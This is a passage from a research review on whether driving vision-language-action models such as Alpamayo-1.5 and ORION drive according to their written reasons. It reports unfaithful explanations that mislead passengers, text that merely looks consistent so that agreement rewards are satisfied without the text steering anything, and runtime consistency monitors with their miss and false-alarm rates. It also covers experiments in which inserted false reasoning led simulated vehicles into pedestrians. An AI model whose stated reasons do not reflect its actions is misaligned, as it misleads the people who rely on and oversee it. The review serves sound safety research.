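A text can also give the right reason for braking without affecting the trajectory. If $b$ depended only on $V$, the pedestrian could still be the cause of the braking, and a text that named her would be correct. But if the model had learned to brake for the painted stripes instead, the text could still name her and be wrong. To find out what the model brakes for and whether the text has any effect, researchers have to change the scene or the text and see what happens to the trajectory.

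### Training with and without reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) studied the question by training several versions of the same model with different information. They built a set of about 50,000 driving examples from recordings of real traffic. For each example, they gave GPT-4.1 a description of the scene and the path the human driver took, and had it write an explanation of that path. Some versions of the model learned to write such an explanation before the trajectory, while others learned to output the trajectory directly. The researchers also withheld the images from some versions and the "priors" from others. The priors are the vehicle's current speed and position, its recent path and its navigation goal.

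They then tested each version in simulations of 14 types of traffic situation. These are the scores and collision rates over three seconds:

| What the model used | Wrote reasons | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and priors | Yes | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| Images and priors | No | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| Priors only | No | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Images only | Yes | 79.2 | 6.6% |

The models scored almost the same whether or not they wrote reasons or could see the road. Song and colleagues conclude that the models plan mostly by extrapolating from the car's recent motion, and that the reasoning is a by-product of training.

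Two further tests support this. In one, the researchers left the images unchanged but added a small sideways component, a tenth of the forward speed, to the vehicle's reported speed. The end of the planned path moved sideways by 8.7 metres in one model and 7.6 in another, both more than the width of a lane. In the other test, they mirrored the recent path, so that a vehicle that had drifted in from the left appeared to have come from the right, and the planned manoeuvre changed sides too. In some of these cases, the written reasoning correctly supported a left turn but the trajectory went right.

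They also measured attention, the weight that the network gives to each part of its input. While the model was producing the trajectory, its final layer gave 27 per cent of its attention to the priors, 19 per cent to the model's own reasoning and under 2 per cent to the images. The 19 per cent is some evidence that the reasoning affects the trajectory, though weak evidence, because a network can give weight to an input that barely changes the result.

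A model with no images can match one with images only if the test hardly requires seeing the road. Most vehicles carry on roughly as before over three seconds, so extrapolating their motion works well. In such a test, reasoning couldn't have helped much even if the model had used it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Comparing models with different training shows whether learning to write reasons improves planning, but not whether a particular model's trajectory depends on what it has just written.

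In Song and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results as it practises, didn't restore the connection. Foutter and colleagues found something similar when they used 200 scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after this kind of training. The training often improved the trajectory even where the text had stayed the same or got worse.

### Editing the text of a finished model

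Manalu and colleagues, who work at the South Korean university KAIST, tested finished models directly. They let each model write its reasoning about a recorded scene, replaced that text with an edited version, and had the model produce a trajectory from the edited text and the original images. They used five edits:

- They deleted the text.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.
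- A language model rewrote the decision, for example from nudging right to nudging left.
- A template negated the decision, so that "stop to yield" became an instruction to proceed.
- They inserted a decision that the model had written about another scene.

Any change of wording can shift a trajectory slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

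$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}},\, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}},\, a_{\text{own}})$$

Here $a_{\text{own}}$ is the trajectory that follows the model's own text, and $D$ is the average displacement error, the mean distance between matching points of two trajectories. If a rewritten decision moves the trajectory by 1 metre and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4 metres, the effect of the meaning is 0.6 metres.

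For comparison, the researchers blanked the cameras, which moved the trajectory by between 2.4 and 3.3 metres on average. The table gives the effect of each edit as a share of that distance. A negative value means the edit moved the trajectory less than the paraphrase did. The ORION results come from 799 scenes in a public collection, and the others from 349 events that NVIDIA recorded.

| Model | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | From another scene |
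|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing their text than to most changes in its meaning, and AutoVLA did so on the public collection too. This is probably because empty or meaningless text is unlike anything in their training, so a large reaction to it doesn't show that they use the text's meaning.

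Of the four models, only Alpamayo-1.5 reacted clearly to all three changes of meaning. Yet deleting its text changed the trajectory no more than paraphrasing it did. In ordinary scenes, the model seems to reach the same trajectory from the images and recent motion, with or without the text. False text can change that trajectory, but the model's own text has little effect on average.

An effect 19 per cent as large as that of blanking the cameras could still matter, because blanking them leaves the model with almost no information about the road. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's planned path about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which at a crosswalk could put the vehicle on the stripes instead of in front of them. As with plan errors, the average can hide a few large shifts among many small ones. The measure records only how far the trajectory moved, so a vehicle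 that sped up after reading "stop" would score as well as one that braked.

### Removing objects from the images

The researchers also erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera frame, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again from the start. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

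The new texts didn't mention the missing object. This is encouraging, because a model that wrote about trucks regardless of the scene would have kept mentioning them. But the new trajectory didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. After the truck was gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed almost the same.

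Manalu and colleagues judged these cases by eye and don't report how often the text and the trajectory disagreed. The example shows that a text can fit the scene without describing what the car is about to do. A passenger who checked the text by looking through the windscreen would see the vehicle on the right, trust the message, and be wrong about the manoeuvre.

### Stated and actual direction

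The simplest test for someone forecasting the vehicle is whether it goes in the direction its text gives. Manalu and colleagues selected the scenes in which the unedited text gave a definite direction, left or right, and checked which side the planned path ended on.

| Model | Scenes in which the directions agreed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, public collection | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA recordings | 66 of 74 | 89% |
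| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA recordings | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA recordings | 71 of 155 | 46% |

By this measure, Alpamayo's own text predicted its direction no better than chance. The typical end points of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only a centimetre apart, compared with seven metres for AutoVLA on the public collection.

The shape of the road could explain much of this. The paper takes the direction from the sideways position of the path's end point and doesn't discuss curves. A vehicle that drives 50 metres along a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres ends up about $50^2/(2 \times 500) = 2.5$ metres to the left of its initial heading. If it also moves one metre to the right within its lane to pass a parked truck, its path still ends 1.5 metres to the left. The test would count this as a contradiction, although the vehicle did what the text described.

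Many of Alpamayo's sentences seem to be about such small movements, since several of the examples that Manalu and colleagues print begin with "nudge". If the roads bend left about as often as right, bends larger than the nudges would push the agreement towards 50 per cent and the gap between typical end points towards zero, as the study found. AutoVLA's seven-metre gap suggests that its texts were mostly about turns at junctions, which are too large for a gentle bend to mask. So it's too early to conclude that Alpamayo's written directions have no effect on its path. But curvature is only a possible explanation, and it doesn't account for scenes like the one with the missing truck.

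Researchers could settle the matter by measuring each path from the centre of the lane instead of from the vehicle's initial heading. They could also keep the scene fixed, change "left" to "right" in the text, and see which way the end point moves. The bend would be the same in both cases, so it would cancel out.

AutoVLA's high agreement also needs scrutiny, because the model receives a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left, which would fit the model's weak reaction to rewritten decisions. Its text would then predict the turn well without causing it, and anyone who knew the route could have made the same prediction.

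### Inserting false reasons in a simulator

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested ORION and both versions of Alpamayo in CARLA, a driving simulator. Replacing a model's text in the simulator affects where the vehicle goes next, and therefore what its cameras show. To check that the replacement procedure did not itself disrupt the driving, the researchers first removed each model's text and put the same text back. Alpamayo's trajectory stayed exactly the same, and ORION's changed by less than 2 millimetres.

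Judged only by whether its text matched its driving, ORION would have looked more trustworthy than Alpamayo-1.5. ORION's planned motion was consistent with the action in its text (speeding up, holding speed or slowing down) over 74 to 100 per cent of the distance driven, depending on the situation. Alpamayo-1.5 scored as low as 13 per cent when it approached a stopped car, partly because of timing. It tended to slow down early and then creep forward while the action in its text was still to slow down. The measure counted this as disagreement, although the vehicle was already slow.

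Replacing the text reversed the ranking. On an empty street, the researchers gave ORION texts describing a pedestrian, an animal or a red light that required it to stop. ORION planned to travel slightly farther in the next three seconds than with its own text. When it kept receiving the pedestrian text, it averaged 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5.

One of ORION's own texts did make it slow down, shortening its planned path by 0.43 metres on average, although the text recommended holding speed on a clear road. When the researchers shuffled the words into nonsense, the path shortened by 0.42 metres. When they replaced every word with "depicts", which ORION uses in all its descriptions of that street, the path shortened by 0.82 metres, and with 150 repetitions of the word in each answer it shortened by 3.7 metres. ORION's text affects its driving, but not through its meaning. The text and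 the driving usually agree because both depend on the same images, as in the formula for braking above. A passenger could use the text to predict what the vehicle will do in familiar conditions, but would learn little about why it acted.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On the same empty street, a text about a stationary car in the lane shortened the model's planned path by 0.39 metres over two seconds, and one about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres. A text telling it to accelerate lengthened the path by 0.08 metres. These changes are small, since a vehicle at 30 km/h covers almost 17 metres in two seconds.

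When the researchers inserted the false text at every step of a drive, the changes accumulated because each new plan started from the lower speed that the previous ones had produced. With the text about a car, the vehicle had travelled 2.1 metres less than normal after two seconds, 10.2 metres less after four, and 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds, which was about a third of the route. On a suburban street, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four normal runs while writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced these texts with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

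They then put obstacles on the simulated road and kept inserting text that described the road as clear and called for acceleration. The vehicle had always stopped when it used its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override the images when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when the obstacle dominates the view. Four runs per obstacle are too few to locate the limit, which probably depends on size, distance and contrast.

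NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on recordings of real roads, so it may have gotten less information than usual from the simulator's artificial images. The researchers therefore treat the sizes of the effects on Alpamayo as upper limits. ORION doesn't have this problem because its training data came from the simulator, CARLA.

The older Alpamayo-R1 reacted much less, and its planned path shortened by only 0.07 metres after the text about a car. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning used to make Alpamayo-1.5's text and actions match. But they also say Alpamayo-1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data than Alpamayo-R1. Manalu and colleagues write that the two models differ only in the final stage of training. If Nguyen and colleagues are right about the extra changes, neither group's comparison can show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

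### Questions about causes

A model could also write bad explanations because it doesn't understand what matters in a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 7,285 questions about real street scenes. It sorts the visible objects by their effect on the vehicle. An active object, such as a green light, affects what the vehicle is doing now. A dormant object, such as a pedestrian who might step off the kerb, has no effect yet but could soon have one. A distractor, such as a van parked well away from the lane, has no plausible effect. The questions ask which objects matter, and what would have happened if one of them had been absent or behaved differently.

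The best of 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6 per cent of questions correctly, while guessing would have scored 45.8 per cent. The best driving VLA scored 69.3 per cent, ORION 57.3 and Alpamayo-1.5 36.9. Scores below the guessing rate don't necessarily mean that a model gets causes backwards, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if their software couldn't read it. ORION got none of the multiple-choice questions right, which the researchers attribute to the format of its answers.

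Most of the driving models were more accurate about active objects than about distractors, and tended to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as causes. If they do the same when they explain their own driving, they might tell a passenger that a parked van affected the vehicle when it didn't.

A model that can answer questions about traffic doesn't necessarily use that knowledge to drive. Across the 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation between correct answers and accurate trajectories. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest trajectory error, 0.68 metres on average, but came seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

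The researchers also asked the models to plan for imaginary changes, such as a light being red instead of green, while the images still showed the original scene. ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7 per cent of cases and Alpamayo-1.5's in 34 per cent. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory clearly changed in the right direction in only 17 per cent of cases.

Finally, the researchers replaced the reasoning of four models, including Alpamayo-1.5 and another driving VLA called OpenREAD, with five contradictory texts in a scene where the vehicle was accelerating through a green light. The texts called for emergency braking, caution, hard acceleration, a left turn, and a right turn. With the images available, each model produced five nearly identical trajectories. When the researchers hid the images, OpenREAD's trajectories began to spread out, but Alpamayo-1.5's didn't, even when they also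 hid the vehicle's recent motion.

These results come from a single scene. The last one is surprising because, with no images and no record of its motion, the model had little to plan from except the text, and both Nguyen and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 reacts to its text even when it has images. The model may have fallen back on a default trajectory, or the inserted text may not have reached the decoder the way the model's own text does.

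### Why the findings on Alpamayo differ

Nguyen and colleagues describe Alpamayo-1.5's text as having a strong causal effect on its driving. Manalu and colleagues find the text only weakly connected to the driving, and Chembu and colleagues call reasoning like this ornamental. The studies tested the same model under very different conditions.

| Study | Scenes | Change to the text | Effect on Alpamayo-1.5 |
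|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Empty simulated street | False stationary car | 0.39 m less travel in a two-second plan; 20.1 m less after 5.9 s of driving |
| Manalu and colleagues | 349 real events | Rewritten decision | Plan moves 0.64 m more than after a paraphrase |
| Chembu and colleagues | One real junction | Five contradictory texts | No visible change |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study measures. The 20.1 metres came from inserting a false text repeatedly for almost six seconds. Manalu and colleagues changed the text once and measured one plan, so their figure is best compared with the 0.39 metres. These two figures still aren't equivalent, since one is a difference in forward travel at two seconds and the other is an average over a whole trajectory. But both are less than a metre, and the study that found a weak connection reported the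 larger one.

"Strong" and "weak" also refer to different things. Nguyen and colleagues report an effect size of about 1, which means that the average change was about as large as the variation around it. This shows that the text affected the plans consistently, but not that it changed them much. Manalu and colleagues compare the change with the effect of blanking the cameras, and by that standard it is modest. Both descriptions would be accurate if the text had a small effect on almost every plan.

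The content of the scenes also matters. Images of an empty street allow a range of speeds, so a text about an obstacle can easily influence the model. In the real events, a truck, a barrier or a pedestrian was often in view, and the edited text contradicted it. The simulator tests with obstacles showed the same pattern within a single study, where the false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Simulated images probably also increased the text's influence. Researchers could separate these explanations by inserting the same false texts into real recordings of empty and busy roads.

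The studies also looked at different parts of the manoeuvre. Nguyen and colleagues measured forward travel, while Manalu and colleagues found poor agreement on left and right. The text could affect speed but have very little effect on steering, even if curved roads explain some of the mismatches.

The evidence suggests that Alpamayo-1.5's text does influence how fast it drives, mainly where the images leave the decision open. Chembu and colleagues' contrary evidence comes from a single junction, which is too little to overturn this. In unusual scenes, though, the text predicts the trajectory poorly. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes. A language model judged that Alpamayo-1.5's text responded appropriately in 16.9 per cent of them and its trajectory in 15.4 per cent. Both responded, and for the same reason, in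 only 4.6 per cent, or about three scenes. In one scene Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that the vehicle would yield to a cyclist, but its trajectory steered without slowing down. Alpamayo-1.5 had never trained on generated images, so it might do better with real hazards, but passengers would most want the text to be right in situations like these.

### Wrong text and correct images

Most of these experiments give a model a false text and treat a small reaction as a sign that its reasoning is unfaithful. But a model that brakes when its cameras show a pedestrian and the text describes a clear road would fail this test, even though braking is the safe choice. Nguyen and colleagues see this as a trade-off, because text that strongly affects the driving causes driving mistakes when it is wrong, while text that has little effect can't explain the driving.

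Researchers could test whether the text determines the manoeuvre by editing the written decision only where the images show more than one safe option. This would avoid penalising safe behaviour. If a vehicle can safely pass a parked van on either side or wait behind it, a faithful model should do whichever of these its text states, since none conflicts with the camera images.

Developers can also train models to match their trajectories to their texts, or add software that compares the two during the drive. Neither step would help if the text and the trajectory agreed but were both wrong. The simulated collisions suggest this is most likely when a pedestrian is near the kerb and takes up little of the image, because the false text had its worst effect in that case. At the crosswalk, a vehicle that wrongly wrote "the road is clear" would be most likely to act on it while the pedestrian there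 was still standing at the edge of the road, when a gentle stop was still possible.

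## Making stated reasons match the trajectory

Developers can try to make a VLA's text match its trajectory when they prepare the training examples, when they train the model with rewards, and while the vehicle is driving. These methods can make the text more accurate or make it agree with the trajectory more often, but researchers have not yet shown that any of them makes the text determine the trajectory.

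### Reasons written with the answer in view

A VLA learns to write reasons from examples that each contain a recorded scene, the path the human driver took, and a text explaining that path. A larger "teacher" model often writes the texts, and developers commonly show it the recorded path first, as Song and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. The teacher then has to justify that path, so if the driver turned right and nothing in the images explains why, it may invent a reason. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the teacher cited a mandatory-turn sign that wasn't there.

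To measure the effect, they had one teacher explain 100 scenes twice, with the same images and instructions, changing only whether the prompt included the driver's path over the next five seconds. Two people then rated the texts without seeing the path or knowing which texts had been written with it. The raters found a severe hallucination, meaning an invented object, event or traffic control that mattered to the decision, in 50 per cent of the texts written with the path and 29 per cent of those written without it. When they compared the two texts for each scene, they preferred the one written without the path in 60.5 per cent of judgements and the one written with it in 24 per cent, with the rest tied.

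The scenes all involved hard braking, stopping or sharp turns, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary driving. With the path hidden, 29 per cent of the texts still contained a serious invention.

A teacher that can't see the path may also recommend something the driver didn't do. Huang and colleagues therefore reveal possible paths later, a procedure they call deferred exposure. The model first sees only the scene, the vehicle's recent motion and the route. It writes its reasons and commits to a decision, such as slowing to a stop. It then sees six trajectories and picks the one closest to that decision. One of the six is close to what the human driver did, and another continues at the current speed and direction.

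They also use this procedure for reinforcement learning. The reward is zero if the model picks the wrong trajectory. If it picks the right one, the reward is the weighted share of checklist items that its reasons cover. In the crosswalk example, the checklist might give two points for mentioning the pedestrian and one each for the crosswalk and the remaining distance. A model that picked the stopping trajectory but left out only the distance would get 0.75.

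The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model for images and text, on 500 difficult scenes. Guessing would pick the right trajectory 17 per cent of the time. Another language model graded the reasons from 0 to 1.

| When the model saw the six trajectories | Reward in training | Right trajectory | Grade for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the scene | No training | 28.1% | Not reported |
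| After its decision | No training | 56.6% | 0.43 |
| With the scene | Right choice | 61.1% | 0.43 |
| After its decision | Right choice | 76.4% | 0.44 |
| After its decision | Right choice and checklist | 77.9% | 0.66 |

Rewarding only the right choice raised accuracy by 20 points but barely improved the reasons. A smaller model's reasons improved somewhat more, from 0.74 to 0.81. Most of the improvement in the larger model's reasons came from the checklist. However, the software that applies the checklist reads the text without the images, and the reward counts only the items that the text covers, so it doesn't directly penalize the model for inventing a sign.

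Copying a teacher's two-stage answers worked even better, with 84.1 per cent accuracy and a grade of 0.93. But the same language model wrote the answers and graded the copies, so the grades may have been biased towards reasoning like its own. Copying also lowered the model's average score on general vision tests from 54.8 to 51.8 per cent.

Even the best of these results doesn't show that the reasons determine the choice, because the model still has the images when it picks a trajectory. Researchers could test this by replacing "slow to a stop" with "continue" before revealing the six trajectories and checking whether the choice changes. The grades measure only how well the text fits the scene.

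### Reasons taken from a planner

A rule-based planner's software can record the calculation that made it brake, so no teacher has to guess the reason. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, turned such records into training examples. They ran three planners in simulation and saved the constraints, candidate manoeuvres, safety checks and scores that led to each trajectory. For each type of scenario, they normally used the planner that drove best, and they discarded drives that ended in a collision or left the road. A program then converted each record into text with separate parts for the scene, the active constraint, the candidates and the decision.

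In one example, a vehicle travelling at 4.3 metres per second is 11.6 metres from a red light. The record fits the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following other vehicles that planners can also use for stopping at lights:

$$a = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_0$ is the target speed of 10 metres per second, $s$ is the distance to the light, and $s^*$ is the gap the planner requires at this speed, 12.9 metres. The last term exceeds 1 because $s$ is shorter than $s^*$. With a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the formula gives −0.27, close to the −0.28 in the record. The program turns this into "Red light at 11.6m. Gap tight (11.6m vs 12.9m needed)", followed by the deceleration. It writes a similar line for every half second until the vehicle stops.

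The numbers in this text come from the calculation that produced the braking, so no teacher had to invent them. The wording can still mislead. A longer version of the text calls 12.9 metres the "safe stopping distance", but the vehicle stops in 10.6 metres. The planner's figure includes a margin for comfort, and the program's wording presents it as the distance the brakes need.

Gao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter network on these examples and compared it with one that learned the same trajectories without text. With three cameras, adding the text cut the average displacement error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 metres, and the share of trajectories with a large error from 8.3 to 6.4 per cent. With eight cameras, it cut the average error from 0.54 to 0.26 metres. A shorter text gave most of the improvement, with average errors of 0.28 metres for three cameras and 0.27 metres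 for eight.

They describe the reasoning as coupled to the motion "by construction". That is true of the planner, but the trained network doesn't run the planner. It learns to produce the reasoning and motion that were paired in its training examples, and it could infer each separately from the images. It might brake because the car ahead has its brake lights on, but give the red light as the reason because red lights and braking usually occur together.

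The text and the trajectory may be more closely connected here than in models that write only "slow down". The line after the one quoted above puts the light at 9.4 metres, so the vehicle must have moved 2.2 metres, and the first point of the trajectory is 2.17 metres ahead. A network could calculate almost the whole trajectory by subtracting the distances in its own text. Researchers could test whether it does by changing those distances and checking whether the trajectory changes to match, but Gao and colleagues report no such test. The lower error shows that the text helped the network learn, but the network may not rely on the text when it drives.

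The experiments were also open loop, and the correct answer was always the planner's trajectory. A network that imitates a planner learns its weaknesses too. IDM-MOBIL, a car-following planner with added rules for changing lanes, handles many junctions poorly, and a network that learned only from it had large errors in about 30 per cent of cases.

### Rewarding agreement

Developers can also reward a model directly when its text and trajectory agree. *WorkDrive* (2026), which covers driving through roadworks, uses a reward that multiplies two scores, one for whether the output has the right format and one for whether the manoeuvre in the text matches the direction in which the trajectory curves. The model produces four answers for each scene, and training makes answers with rewards above the average of the four more likely and those below it less likely.

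This training raised agreement from 80.2 to 100 per cent and lowered the collision rate from 11.5 to 7.0 per cent. The average displacement error rose by about 3 per cent over the two shorter horizons and fell by 3 per cent over the longest. The fall in collisions is encouraging because the reward doesn't include collisions. But the 100 per cent agreement is less impressive because the test measured what the training rewarded.

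Agreement can reach 100 per cent without the text having any effect on the trajectory. Suppose the model chooses its path entirely from the images. At one set of cones it produces four paths to the right, and it writes "right" for three of them and "left" for the fourth. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75, so training makes the three matching answers slightly more likely and the fourth much less likely. After enough training, the model always writes "right", which matches the path. The path itself has not changed, and if an engineer edited the text to "left", the vehicle would still go right.

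The reward depends only on whether the text and trajectory match, so this model can earn the same reward as one that learned to follow its text. Chembu and colleagues think current driving models produce text alongside the trajectory instead of deriving the trajectory from it. The intervention results for Alpamayo-1.5 were more mixed, though its text had small effects.

A consistency reward can also misidentify which answers agree. A reward based on curvature could penalise a correct text on a bend, where the road's curve can hide a small movement within the lane. NVIDIA used a similar reward to train Alpamayo-R1, matching phrases in the text against labels calculated from speed, acceleration and curvature. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) reconstructed this procedure from its published description. Their version's results differed from human judgement on 30 of 100 pairs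 of texts and trajectories. NVIDIA's own version may be more accurate, but errors that frequent would teach a model to match the labels instead of what the vehicle does.

Foutter and colleagues use a broader reward. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, then produces a trajectory. A separate trained model, Pinocchio, checks whether:

- the description fits the images
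- the justification follows from the description
- the decision follows from the justification
- the trajectory carries out the decision
- the trajectory also fits the justification.

These checks could catch an invented road sign, which a reward for matching directions would miss. Training with Pinocchio raised the researchers' measure of faithfulness by 4 per cent over training for agreement between text and action, and by 18 per cent over training for accurate trajectories alone. The model was 1.6 times as responsive to rare hazards in edited images as a leading existing model.

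But "faithfulness" here means passing checks on what the model wrote and did. Foutter and colleagues prove that a model whose text determines its actions would pass every check if the checks were perfect. They acknowledge that a model could also pass them all while calculating its trajectory some other way. Rewarding causation would require editing the text during training and checking that the trajectory changed accordingly, which they consider generally impractical.

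### Checking the text while driving

A vehicle can also compare each text with its trajectory before acting on it. This is hard because the text refers to lanes and other road users, while the trajectory is a list of positions. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that adds information about the lanes and tested it on Alpamayo-1.5.

In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because a trash bin was encroaching on its lane. Its trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the vehicle's initial heading, but this was consistent with the text because the lane bent right. The monitor takes the possible routes from a detailed map, finds the one that the trajectory follows most closely, and measures the distance of each trajectory point from the centre of that lane. Relative to the centre, the vehicle moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, a leftward nudge of 1.5 metres.

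The monitor gives the text, the positions and these lane measurements to another model, the judge, which scores their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. Yu and colleagues compared four judges, three of which are language models that write out their reasoning. The fourth, Jev 1.14, only returns a probability for each score. People had found that 26 of 100 trajectories didn't match their texts, and the monitors had to identify those 26.

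| Judge | Lane measurements | Mismatches found, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | Yes | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

The lane measurements helped every judge, mainly by reducing false alarms on curved roads. This supports the suspicion that bends explain some of the apparent contradictions between Alpamayo's stated and actual directions. But people who could see the road still found a mismatch in 26 per cent of cases, so bends don't explain all of the contradictions.

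The monitor can't yet check a statement such as "yield to the cyclist" because it has no information about other road users. It would need to forecast when the cyclist will reach the point where the two paths cross. Suppose the forecast is three seconds, and the vehicle is 20 metres from that point, travelling at 30 km/h. If its trajectory holds that speed, the vehicle arrives after 2.4 seconds and doesn't yield. If the trajectory brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle stops after about 17 metres and does yield. The result of the check would depend on the forecast as well as the trajectory.

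A bigger limitation is that all 100 texts in the test were reliable. Yu and colleagues started with 150 and removed 50 that people judged to be false, unsafe or illogical, mostly because they described something the images didn't support. Texts were reliable in 40 of 52 cases about following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding. A driverless vehicle has nobody on board to remove unreliable texts, and the monitor will pass a false text if the trajectory matches it.

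### What to do after an alarm

Mismatches are a useful warning of danger. Of the 26 trajectories that didn't match their texts, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. The best monitor raised an alarm for all 7. It also raised 18 alarms for safe trajectories, so if the vehicle made an emergency stop after every alarm, most stops would be unnecessary, and some could surprise the driver behind.

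The best monitor also wrongly flagged 4 of 74 matching pairs, or about 5 per cent. At ten plans a second, that rate would produce more than 300 false alarms in a ten-minute trip. The rate on ordinary roads could be quite different, because Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety.

The right response to an alarm depends on how serious a mistake would be. At the strictest setting, where only a score of 1 raises an alarm, 77 to 88 per cent of alarms were correct, but the monitor found only 27 to 42 per cent of the mismatches. That setting might suit triggering a fallback manoeuvre, such as one that safety layers keep ready. At the most lenient setting, the monitor found at least 88 per cent of mismatches, but more than half of the alarms were false. An engineer could use those alarms to select recordings for review. A vehicle could also respond to an alarm by not showing the text to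 its passengers, which would avoid giving them a false forecast without affecting the driving.

It could also wait to see whether the mismatch persists, since the next plan may correct it. With the Qwen judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 per cent, but lowered the share of mismatches found from 88 to 60 per cent. Waiting would add only a tenth of a second if the judge could keep up with the planner.

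An alarm doesn't show whether the text or the trajectory is wrong. Computing a new plan may fix either, but if the vehicle always changed its trajectory to fit the text, it would sometimes replace a good trajectory with a bad one. Yu and colleagues tested the monitor only on recorded plans, so nobody yet knows whether acting on its alarms would make a vehicle safer.

### The cost in computing time

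Alpamayo-1.5 produces a plan every tenth of a second in these tests. The DeepSeek judge takes 3.75 seconds per check, so it could examine about one plan in 38. During one check, a vehicle at 30 km/h covers 31 metres, more than the distance to the crosswalk in the earlier examples. Jev can nearly keep up, but it gave false alarms on 30 per cent of matching pairs. Successive plans overlap, so checking every one may be unnecessary, but a check that finishes after the manoeuvre has begun can't provide an advance explanation.

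Writing the reasons takes time too. In Gao and colleagues' red-light example, adding a short explanation makes the model's whole answer almost four times as long, and adding a detailed one makes it more than eight times as long. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, cites a comparison in which a model that wrote out its reasoning took 6.58 seconds. In the same comparison, OneVL, which replaces the text with a few internal numerical codes, took 4.46 seconds and drove slightly better, scoring 88.8 compared with 88.3. Both are far too slow to replan several times a second, though faster hardware would help.

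Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful during training, after which a model can drive with shorter text or none. That would save time, but a vehicle that no longer writes reasons has none to show a passenger or for a monitor to check. Some developers compromise by having the model write reasons only in uncertain or risky scenes. An explanation would be most useful in those scenes, but the vehicle may also have the least time to write one.

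## Testing how well a driving policy can be predicted

Engineers can measure how predictable a driving policy is without relying on any explanations it generates. They run it in chosen scenes, record what it does, and compare the recordings with one another or with a forecast.

| Test | Input | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | One scene, run many times | Spread of the trajectories | The policy may make the same mistake every time |
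| Perturbation | A scene and an altered copy | Change in the trajectory | Alterations that nobody tried |
| Scenario search | A scene and a list of what may change | Smallest change found that flips the decision | How often such scenes occur on real roads |
| Forecasting | Scenes stopped before the manoeuvre, and a forecaster | Score for the forecasts | Whether the forecaster knows the reason |

### Running the same scene again

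In a repetition test, an engineer runs one scene many times and changes only the random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices. Suppose she runs the crosswalk scene 50 times and records how far the vehicle travels in three seconds. In 25 runs it brakes at once and travels 16 metres, and in the other 25 it holds its speed and travels 25 metres. The average is 20.5 metres, a distance it never travelled, and the standard deviation is 4.5 metres. She should therefore also report the share of runs in which the vehicle yielded.

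Scores may not vary when an open-loop test is repeated. *SUV* (2026) reports six repeats of a test on 12,146 recorded scenes, using the same trained model and seed. The average scores were identical to two decimal places.

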